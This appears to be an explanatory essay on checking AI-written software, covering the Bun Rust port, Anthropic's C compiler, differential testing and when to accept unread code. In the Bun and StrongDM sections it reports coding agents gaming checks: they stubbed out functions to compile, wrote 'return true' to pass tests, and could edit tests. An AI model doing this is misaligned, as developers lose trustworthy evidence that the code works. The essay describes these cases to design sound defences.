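AI systems can already prove some kernels equivalent to their references, and future systems might do the same for whole applications. A proof would cover every sequence of requests, including two clerks acting at the same moment, so it would be much stronger than the four refund tests.

Proofs would help with parts of the shop's code. A developer could state that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid, and a proof that the code obeys this rule would rule out an $800 refund on a $400 order. The developer could also state that customers can never see each other's orders. Rules like these are short, nearly every shop wants them, and they rarely change.

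The approval rule is harder. A direct translation into logic would be:

for every refund r: if paid(r) and amount(r) > 500, then some m exists with manager(m) and approved(m, r)

A program that pays two refunds of $300 satisfies this rule, so a proof would succeed even if the owner wanted to prevent split refunds. The rule also doesn't specify the currency of `amount` or whether m may be the person who requested the refund, and it omits audit records. Every policy question from the earlier table is still open, and the proof assistant will accept whichever answers someone writes into the definitions.

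AI systems still make many mistakes when they write specifications, and even a better model would need the owner's decisions. It could get them through plain-language questions such as "If a clerk refunds $300 twice on one order, should the second refund need approval?" The owner can answer without learning logic, but someone who knows logic then has to check that the formula matches her answer.

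A proof about the shop's code would also have to make assumptions about software that the shop doesn't control. Suppose the payment company sends a refund but its confirmation gets lost. The shop's program can't tell whether the refund went through, and if it tries again, the customer might be paid twice. A proof that every refund is paid exactly once would need an accurate description of how the payment company handles repeated requests, and the company could change its behavior at any time.

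An application's specification can also change after the first proof, whereas the definition of softmax stays the same. If the owner decides that the $500 limit should apply to each customer per week, someone has to write a new specification, check it with her, and prove the program correct again.

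## Ports, compilers and whole-program speedups

Suppose the shop's owner wants her existing program rewritten in a newer programming language. Unlike the new refund feature, this job has a reference, because the old program already contains most of the decisions about how the shop should behave. For example, the new program should handle two $300 refunds the same way the old one does.

Much ordinary software work has a reference of this kind. A port copies an older program, a compiler follows the rules of a programming language, and a speedup should leave the results unchanged.

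### Running the old and new programs side by side

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and reporting every difference in what they do. Comparing a kernel with its reference is a simple case, because a kernel only takes arrays and returns arrays. A shop also reads the clock, changes a database and sends emails, so its harness has more to control:

```python
for request in recorded_requests:
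    old_db, new_db = restore(snapshot), restore(snapshot)
    a = old_shop(request, old_db, clock=request.time)
    b = new_shop(request, new_db, clock=request.time)
    if clean(a) != clean(b) or old_db.rows() != new_db.rows():
        report(request, a, b)
```

Here `a` and `b` hold everything the programs send out, including web pages, emails and payment requests. A stand-in for the payment company records the payment requests, so that replaying a year of refunds doesn't pay anyone twice. Both programs start from the same copy of the database and use the time of the original request. Otherwise, a rule such as "refunds within 30 days" could give different answers even if both programs implement it correctly.

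The `clean` function removes values that may differ, such as random order numbers. To find them, a tester can run the old program twice and note which values change. The test doesn't check anything `clean` removes, so the list of removed values should be short.

Recorded requests resemble real use, but they include only what customers have already done. If no one paid in euros during the recording period, the test won't cover euro payments. The tester can add invented requests without working out the right answers, because the old program supplies them.

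The old program's answers may also be wrong. Suppose it rounds the tax on each item when it should round only the total. A port that corrects this mistake fails the comparison. Somebody has to keep a list of known bugs and decide which ones the new program should reproduce, since customers or other software may depend on them.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. He kept having to fix bugs such as code that used memory after freeing it. The Rust compiler rejects many programs with such bugs.

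In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ported all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days in May, with him as the only engineer supervising. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He isn't a neutral judge, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

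The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also worked out how long each piece of memory had to last.
2. Agents translated the 1,448 files, keeping the structure of the original. For each translation, two other agents looked for bugs without seeing the first agent's reasoning.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
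4. Agents fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

In the third step, Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, and some did so by replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones. He noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

The port relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run on either version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The tests work like a stored differential test, because each one records how the old version behaved.

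Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* cites critics who objected that some tests were changed so the Rust version would pass. Both claims could be true. One test, for example, passed only if a settings file with tables nested 25,000 deep caused an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Changing that test would be reasonable, but an agent that can edit tests freely could also hide a real mistake, so a person should approve each change.

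### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and then broke. That is about one for every 28,000 lines, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes these four:

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust leaves `debug_assert!` lines out of release builds, including any work they do | Live updating of some React pages broke, but only in release builds |
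| A Rust function crashes on an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version ignored the last one | Reading certain text crashed Bun |
| An agent left a placeholder for the size of a table | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272 |
| The new code looked for colour markers after inserting package names instead of before | The name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |

None of these four bugs required anyone to decide what Bun should do, because the old version already did the right thing. The tests lacked inputs that would trigger the bugs, such as text with an odd number of bytes. A differential test could have caught all four if it had used release builds and more varied inputs.

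As with kernels, comparing outputs can miss memory errors. Rust programmers mark code `unsafe` when the compiler can't fully check its memory use. Calling a function without this mark should never cause a memory error. An AI-generated audit published by Bun (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after all the tests passed. It also listed functions that lacked the mark but could still cause memory errors, and recommended fixing those first.

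Tero Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun for years, argues that so many unsafe blocks suggest the port failed to deliver the promised memory safety (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). However, Zig doesn't mark unsafe code, so the count doesn't show that the Rust version is less safe than the Zig one. According to Sumner, about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks in July, and most of the blocks were a single line.

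The team has since added fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzing Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript and CSS, had led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs.

Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, two months before the stable release. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed the switch by finding the unreleased version's number in his own copy. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change.

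The stable release, version 1.4.0, still had problems. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues and label at least 15 as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early. Version 1.4.0 also contained many new features, so the port probably didn't cause all of these regressions. But Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occurred in the Rust version.

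Prisma, a company that tested the new version on its own cloud service, found that the port helped. Prisma still wants people to audit the unsafe code, review the translation, and rework it in pieces small enough to understand.

### When the old version is the wrong reference

Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. If the two behave differently, a perfect port of Bun would copy the difference, so the team also runs Node's own tests. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the release announcement, reports that Bun passes 403 of 415 tests for web requests but only 22 of 110 for the debugging interface. Bun now passes 1,517 more tests than it did in version 1.3. A comparison with the old Bun alone would have counted each of these as a change in behaviour.

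A reference can also be insecure. Until version 1.4.1, Bun's `fetch` function could check a website's security certificate against a name in the request instead of the name in the address. Some applications let users choose that name, so Bun's developers called this an insecure default and changed it. A differential test that used the old version as its reference would have flagged the fix as an error.

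### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler can be checked against the rules of its language and against other compilers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access and worked without active human intervention. The compiler has about 100,000 lines and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including a demanding one from GCC, a widely used open-source compiler.

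Next, the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, but they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as the oracle:

1. Compile most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. Start the resulting system.
3. If it works, the new compiler probably handled the selected files correctly.
4. If it fails, compile some of the selected files with GCC instead and try again, until only the faulty ones remain.

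If only one of 1,000 files is faulty, repeatedly halving the selection finds it in ten rounds. Different agents could now work on different files. Some files worked individually but failed when paired, so the agents also had to test combinations.

The method compares how the compiled programs behave, because two correct compilers can produce different machine code, so it doesn't measure speed. Even with all its optimisations on, the new compiler produced slower programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and adding new features often broke existing ones.

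Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warns that the check has to be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He used to break into companies' products to find their weaknesses, and he worries about programmers deploying code they have never verified.

### Eleven bugs that random programs found

John Regehr, a computer scientist, later tested the compiler with YARPGen, a tool that writes random C and C++ programs. A tester compiles each program with two compilers, runs both versions and compares the results. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr report in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* that the tool had already helped them find more than 220 bugs in established compilers, including GCC, so the reference compiler is sometimes wrong too.

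The random programs have to avoid what C calls undefined behaviour. For example, C doesn't define the result of adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so two correct compilers may give different answers. Reporting such a difference would be a false alarm, like rejecting a kernel because it rounds differently.

Regehr fixed 11 bugs in the compiler, at least one of which involved a faulty shortcut for 64-bit arithmetic. The compiler sometimes did a calculation in 32 bits and lost the information about whether the result could be negative. In 32 bits, −1 and 4,294,967,295 have the same pattern of ones and zeros, so −1 could turn into 4,294,967,295 when the compiler extended the number back to 64 bits. The program would compile and run normally but give the wrong answer.

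After the fixes, about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and another 200,000 from a similar tool, Csmith, revealed no more wrong results. If the tests are independent, 200,000 passes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 200,000. This bound applies only to the kind of program each tool generates. The main fault that SpecBench's hidden tests revealed in a Claude-written C compiler was that it accepted invalid programs. Neither tool can find this fault, because both generate only valid programs.

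The compiler had passed large test suites before Regehr found these bugs, so a company that ports an important program will probably need random or recorded inputs as well as the existing tests.

### Translating kernels between languages

GPU kernels also need porting. NVIDIA's *Automating GPU Kernel Translation with AI Agents* describes agents that translate kernels from Python to Julia, a language popular in scientific computing. Both versions use NVIDIA's cuTile system, in which a kernel handles whole blocks of numbers at once.

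As with Bun, the dangerous mistakes are in code that looks right. Python counts from 0 and Julia from 1, so `ct.bid(1)` refers to the second dimension of the work in Python and the first in Julia. For two square matrices in Julia, `*` does matrix multiplication, while `.*` multiplies matching entries. Using the wrong index or operator can produce wrong numbers without an error message.

NVIDIA gave the agent 17 rules about such traps, worked examples, and a program that checks for common mistakes before the kernel runs. With this help, the agent translated a matrix multiplication in about four minutes without human intervention. The tests use a different tolerance for each number format.

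The two languages store matrices in different orders, and confusing the orders can swap rows and columns. A symmetric matrix is unchanged by such a swap, so a test that uses only symmetric matrices could miss the mistake. Rectangular matrices of random numbers make a better test.

NVIDIA's own example is hard to check by reading. NVIDIA warns against giving the running total the shape (TM, TN), but the Julia code printed above the warning uses that shape. The code may still be correct, depending on how the calling program arranges its matrices. Comparing its output with the Python version's on a few rectangular matrices would show whether it is.

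### Speeding up a whole program

The original program is a convenient reference for checking a faster version. *GSO* (2025) tests whether AI agents can speed up real software projects. In each task, an agent gets a copy of a project and must make it faster without breaking it. Tests check the results and measure the running time, and the target is the speed that a human developer achieved with a real change to the project. The leading agents of early 2025 fell well short of that target, but those results are weak evidence about current models. The SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency benchmarks use similar tasks.

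Checks like these can pass an incorrect speedup if the tests are weak. Suppose the shop's monthly sales report takes 40 seconds, and an agent makes it almost instant by saving the total and reusing it. A test that produces the report once gets the right number. But if a customer then receives a refund, the saved total is out of date. To catch this error, the test has to produce the report, record a refund and produce the report again.

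Yu and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected almost a fifth of the bug fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Incorrect speedups may also pass weak tests, but they should be easier to catch because a speedup is meant to leave the program's results unchanged. In a sales program, for example, a tester can run thousands of random sequences of sales, refunds and reports through the old and new versions and compare the totals. Bug fixes are harder to check because the old program is wrong in at least one respect, so someone has to work out the right answer.

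The speedup of a whole program also depends on the baseline. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduces a tool that checks TypeScript programs for type errors. The tool is a port of an existing checker and passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests. On a project with 10,947 files, it took 1.75 seconds, while the original took 12.58 seconds on its default settings and 5.88 seconds with 16 parallel checkers. The port is therefore 7.2 or 3.4 times as fast, depending on whether users would change the number of checkers.

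### When the goal is a score

According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, AlphaEvolve, as well as improving kernels, found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices.

The old circuit serves as a reference, because the new one must give the same results. The new scheduling rule can make different choices from the old one as long as no machine gets more work than it can hold, and a program can score each rule by how much capacity it wastes. This works only if the score includes everything Google cares about, so whoever designs it has to anticipate problems. For example, a rule scored only on wasted capacity might leave one team's jobs waiting for hours.

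### Why the reference matters more than the chip

These cases don't fit a simple division between kernels and application code. Bun and a C compiler run on ordinary processors, yet automatic checks provided most of the evidence that they behaved correctly. Some GPU code, meanwhile, has no reference to check it against. If a game designer asks for fog that looks menacing, a person has to look at the fog to judge whether it does, even though the code that draws it may run across thousands of GPU threads.

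A reference makes it possible to test a program automatically, but it doesn't make the tests complete, especially when the program has a large interface. Bun deals with files, networks, several operating systems and thousands of other people's packages, and nearly 1.4 million checks still missed errors that users could run into.

A reference is also useful only for checking behaviour that should stay the same. If the shop's owner asks for a port and a new refund rule at once, a difference between the old and new programs could be a mistake or the change she wanted. It is easier to port the program first, compare it with the old one, and then add the rule. Sumner kept changes in behaviour to a minimum during the translation.

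Even a port that behaves perfectly needs people who can maintain it. Sumner kept the Rust code close to the Zig code so that his team would still recognise it, and he read much of it himself. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed Anthropic's C compiler and was generally impressed. Lattner expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting and translating programs, which would make design decisions more important.

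## Deciding which AI-written code to accept without reading it

Some companies already accept a lot of AI-written code that nobody has read, mainly because their reviewers can't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. AI use probably accounts for only part of the rise, since the study's main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

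Reviewing changed as much as writing:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Because the total tripled and the share reviewed by a person fell, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

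*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar trend in more than 2,000 open-source AI code repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell by 64% on pull requests with signs of AI use and by 54% on the rest, some of which probably used AI too. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, but people reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that submit them in bulk.

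### What a flat revert rate leaves out

At the company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled while reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) stayed at about the same share of all pull requests or fell slightly. This is good evidence that the extra code didn't cause a large increase in obvious breakages.

But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo it. A developer who repairs the faulty line instead leaves no revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Some faults, such as a refund page that trusts a false "manager" role, could go unnoticed for years, and developers rarely revert code just because it is hard to change. A flat revert rate on three times as many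 changes also means three times as many reverts.

A company can learn more by having someone carefully read a random sample of the changes it accepted unread. If the reader finds no serious fault in 50 of them, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the changes it accepted unread have a serious fault that such a reading would find.

### Six steps

It is better to decide which code can go unread before reviewers run out of time. The decision can follow these steps:

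1. Name the reference or specification. It can be an older program, a formula, or written rules that someone with the authority to decide has approved. If nobody can name one, settle the open questions first.
2. List what the checks don't cover, such as rare inputs, attacks, speed, memory errors or how hard the code is to change.
3. Find out who wrote the checks, and whether the code's author could see or change them.
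4. Limit what the code can reach, including files, networks, passwords, customer data and money.
5. Estimate the harm if an error goes unnoticed for a month, and whether anyone could reverse it.
6. Choose how much to read.

The first three steps show how likely an error is to get through, and the next two show how much harm it could do. Limits come before the estimate of harm because they can reduce the harm.

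| Choice | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept the code on its checks | A reference covers nearly everything that matters, the author couldn't change the checks, and people can reverse an error cheaply |
| Read only the interface and the tests | The checks have known gaps, but the code can reach little and errors are reversible |
| Read every line | An error could be expensive or permanent, and the checks might miss it |

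A rough calculation can help with the last step. Suppose reading a change takes $100 of a developer's time, the change has a 1% chance of containing a serious error the checks missed, and reading would catch half of such errors. Reading then pays for itself if the error would cost more than $20,000. The probabilities are usually guesses, but the calculation shows why the same amount of reading can be worth the money for some changes and not others.

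Osmani (2026) proposes a similar rule in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*. He would accept agents' code unread only where the check takes little effort, runs often and is hard to fake. People would still read the code for logins, billing and public interfaces, where mistakes can do serious harm and tests may not reveal them.

### A softmax kernel and the code that launches it

A company wants to use an AI-written softmax kernel in the system that serves its language model. PyTorch's softmax is the reference. The specification also gives the number format, the row lengths, and the correct handling of −∞, which attention needs.

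The kernel can do little besides read and write GPU memory. But AI systems often deliver it with host code, the ordinary program that prepares the data and launches the kernel. Host code runs with all the permissions of the serving system, so it can open files, read customers' prompts and send data over the network. A test that compares softmax outputs will not detect any of this.

The simplest solution is for people to write the host code once and let the AI supply only the kernel:

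```python
def softmax(x):
    rows, n = x.shape
    if (x.dtype != torch.float32 or n not in TESTED_LENGTHS
            or not x.is_contiguous()):
        return torch.softmax(x, dim=-1)      # fall back to PyTorch
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    launch(ai_kernel, blocks=rows, threads=256, args=(x, out, n))
    return out
```

Here `launch` stands for whatever library call starts the kernel. The function sends rows of any untested length to PyTorch, so untested lengths reduce speed instead of accuracy. A CUDA source file can contain host code as well as kernels, so the harness should reject a submission that contains anything besides GPU functions.

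If the kernel gives slightly wrong numbers, the model's answers may get worse, but an engineer can switch back to PyTorch within minutes. Memory errors are more serious because they can leak data, and switching back doesn't undo a leak. A serving system often processes several customers' requests together, so a kernel that reads past the end of its row could mix one customer's data into another's answer.

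The company should therefore require either a proof that covers memory access or clean memcheck runs at every row length in `TESTED_LENGTHS`, in addition to the output comparison and the other sanitizers. If the kernel passes, the company can accept it unread, but someone should read every line of the host code. It also makes sense to start with a small share of the traffic and compare some live outputs with PyTorch's.

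### A ported parser

The web shop imports price lists from its suppliers. An AI system ports the parser, which turns each list into products and prices, from C to Rust.

The reference is the old parser, along with a list of its known bugs and a decision about each one. The developer runs both versions on several years of saved price lists and on random variations of them. The agent can see some of the saved lists while it works, but the developer keeps the rest for a final test. The agent can't edit any of the tests.

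These checks provide little evidence of how the parser handles inputs designed to cause trouble, such as a list with 100,000 nested brackets, so the developer adds such inputs to the tests and limits the parser's time and memory. A parser needs only text as input and returns only data, so it can run in a separate process without access to the network or the database. It rarely needs Rust's `unsafe` blocks, and one line in the program makes the compiler reject them in the parser's own code.

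The worst likely error is a wrong price. The shop can limit the harm by holding back any import that changes a price by more than 20%, and it can import the saved lists again after fixing a bug. The developer can therefore accept the parser after reading only its interface, the tests and the list of permitted differences.

That would be too little for a parser that handles web addresses or login data, because attackers choose the inputs. The software company cubic reports finding a critical flaw that let people bypass the login check in Cloudflare's AI-written rebuild of Next.js, a framework for building websites. The AI agents that wrote it had worked from more than 1,700 of Next.js's own tests. Cubic sells code-review software, so it has an interest in reporting such flaws, but tests written to check features could plausibly miss an attack.

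### The refund feature

The shop's owner first has to answer the questions her two sentences left open. Suppose she decides that the $500 limit applies to the total refunded on an order, and that managers may approve their own refunds. A developer, not the agent that writes the feature, turns these answers into tests and hides some of the tests from the agent.

The tests could still miss a false role or two requests that arrive together, and money paid to a fraudster seldom comes back. Reading every line would be safest, but the developer can shrink the part that needs it by putting all payments behind one short function:

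```python
def pay_refund(order_id, amount, session):
    with refund_lock():                      # one refund at a time
        order = load_order(order_id)
        total = order.refunded + amount
        if amount <= 0 or total > order.paid:
            raise Rejected("invalid amount")
        if total > 500 and not is_manager(session.user):
            raise Rejected("needs a manager")
        if refunded_today() + amount > 2000:
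            raise Rejected("daily limit reached")
        record_and_pay(order, amount, session.user)
```

The function gets the user's identity from the server's login record, so editing a message in the browser doesn't help an attacker. Only this function has the payment company's password, and the rest of the feature can't change payment records. If the owner checks the accounts every week, an error elsewhere in the feature can cost her at most $14,000 before she sees it.

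The developer reads every line of this function and the functions it calls. For the pages that show a refund's status, reading the interface and the tests is probably enough to prevent serious harm. But it won't keep the code tidy, and untidy code was one of the maintainers' complaints in METR's study.

### What people read instead of the code

In all three cases, people still read a good deal, but more of what they read is the specification, the harness and the permissions. Osmani gives the example of reviewing a 200-line plan before an agent starts, instead of working out the same decisions from 2,000 lines of generated code.

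Accepting code without reading it saves more time when the company can often reuse what people read instead. Once people have read a softmax specification and its harness, the company can reuse them for every new candidate kernel, as it can with LARK's trust boundary. The refund rules apply to only one feature, and reading them carefully may take nearly as long as reading the code.

The harness and the permissions need the same protection as the tests, so a person should approve every change to them, however small.

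### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems. In February 2026, it described a team that accepts all its code based on checks. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, writes that the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy is StrongDM's chief technology officer and started the team with two others in July 2025.

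Ordinary tests weren't enough. The agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test, and they could rewrite any test stored with the code. The team replaced many tests with what it calls scenarios, which describe a user completing a whole task, and often kept them outside the code. Agents act out the scenarios again and again, and a language model judges the results. The team's main measure is

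satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

The software has to work with outside services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack, a chat program. Running thousands of tests an hour on the real services would exceed their usage limits and could do damage, so agents built working imitations of six of them.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team as an invited guest in October 2025, when it already had working demonstrations. He compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but effective. He was surprised that the team used the method for security software, which he calls the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed AI code.

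StrongDM's method may save reviewers' time, but the testing that replaces them is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. By comparison, developers at the company that He and colleagues studied spent an average of $856 a month on Claude Code, their main AI tool.

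Hiding the scenarios and imitating outside services are sensible precautions, and other companies could copy them. The satisfaction score is a weaker basis for trusting security software. If 1% of the runs check that former employees can't log in, a program that lets all of them in could still score 99%. Attackers also look for actions that no scenario describes.

The imitations can also be wrong. If a model misreads Okta's documentation the same way in writing both the program and the imitation, the two will work together, but the program will fail on the real service. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, told Willison's readers that the team tests them against widely used client libraries, which programs use to connect to the real services. That should catch many such mistakes, because the team's agents didn't write the libraries.

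Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes and judges the code, so it may miss the same faults at both stages. It also asks who would be liable if an error that no person saw let an intruder in. No industry standard sets a minimum satisfaction score, and software contracts still use disclaimers written for code that people had reviewed.

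### Evidence from outside StrongDM

Almost all the public evidence about the factory comes from StrongDM. McCarthy's account includes no defect rate, satisfaction score or count of security incidents, and Willison saw demonstrations but didn't audit the product.

The closest thing to an independent check is an informal review of CXDB, a program StrongDM's agents wrote for storing AI conversations. StrongDM published the code. In *Building Attractor*, a copy of a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a programmer who looked through a few files for several minutes reported several likely bugs and many places where the program silently ignores errors. Another reader noticed that the instructions refer to a software package that doesn't exist. A StrongDM team member thanked the programmer and promised to set agents to work on them. A few minutes' reading can't establish a defect rate, but it found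 problems that the factory's own checks had missed.

Another company, HumanLayer, tried a similar approach and gave it up. Horthy (2026), in *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, says his firm stopped reading its code in July 2025. Eventually the agents couldn't fix a fault that had taken the site down, and he had to work through code that nobody had read for three months. He blames the way developers train coding models. Training can reward a model within minutes for passing a test, but the problems caused by a bad design appear months later, too late to affect the reward. This is one firm's experience, from before the latest models, and Horthy sells tools for people who work with coding agents. Horthy also cites a report from the company Faros AI that incidents and bugs per developer have risen sharply, whereas He and colleagues found that revert rates stayed flat.

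Horthy's experience is a reason for someone to stay familiar with code even after it passes its checks, at least when the company can't easily discard and regenerate it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test this familiarity at AI companies by picking a piece of work and asking the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, any release that depended on that work would have to wait. Nobody has yet shown how well such audits work, but a small team could try the same exercise on a few changes a month.

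### How much an AI reviewer can replace

AI tools reviewed 84% of the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such tools find bugs, using 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. Each had introduced a bug that someone later reported and fixed. Eight AI reviewers, built from four models, and Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist reviewed every pull request. Three other models judged whether any comment identified the known bug.

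The best AI reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged the tool only by how useful its comments were would probably overestimate how many bugs it finds. All four models found more bugs when asked to criticise and revise their own reviews. GPT-5.2, one of the two best, found 46% of the most serious bugs and 27% of the medium ones.

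Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and shouldn't decide what to merge, but their results don't show that people do better. The projects had merged all 174 pull requests, so any human reviewers had missed these bugs too. Finding a third of the bugs that the original process missed is valuable. Newer models than GPT-5.2 may find more, but two thirds is a lot to miss for a reviewer whose approval replaces a person's.

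*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, and suggests accepting a change only if several agents all approve it. If three agents each miss two thirds of the bugs independently, all three will miss about 30% of them, or (2/3)³. But if they all miss the same bugs, 67% will still get through. The paper acknowledges this risk when related models write and review the code, and recommends specialised models for security.

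Agents can also agree on a flaw that doesn't exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including some told to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test on the software showed that the flaw didn't exist. False reports take people's time to sort out. The paper notes that the open-source project curl ended its reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

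AI reviewers look more promising as an extra source of bug reports. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) reports that the database company Materialize has successfully used them since February 2026 to find bugs in existing code and in pull requests before merging. storaged (2026), a project that maintains storage tools for Linux, used a model to review about 100,000 lines of C, which would have been a huge job for a person. A report is most useful if it includes an input that makes the program fail, because a developer can run the program on that input instead of trusting the reviewer.
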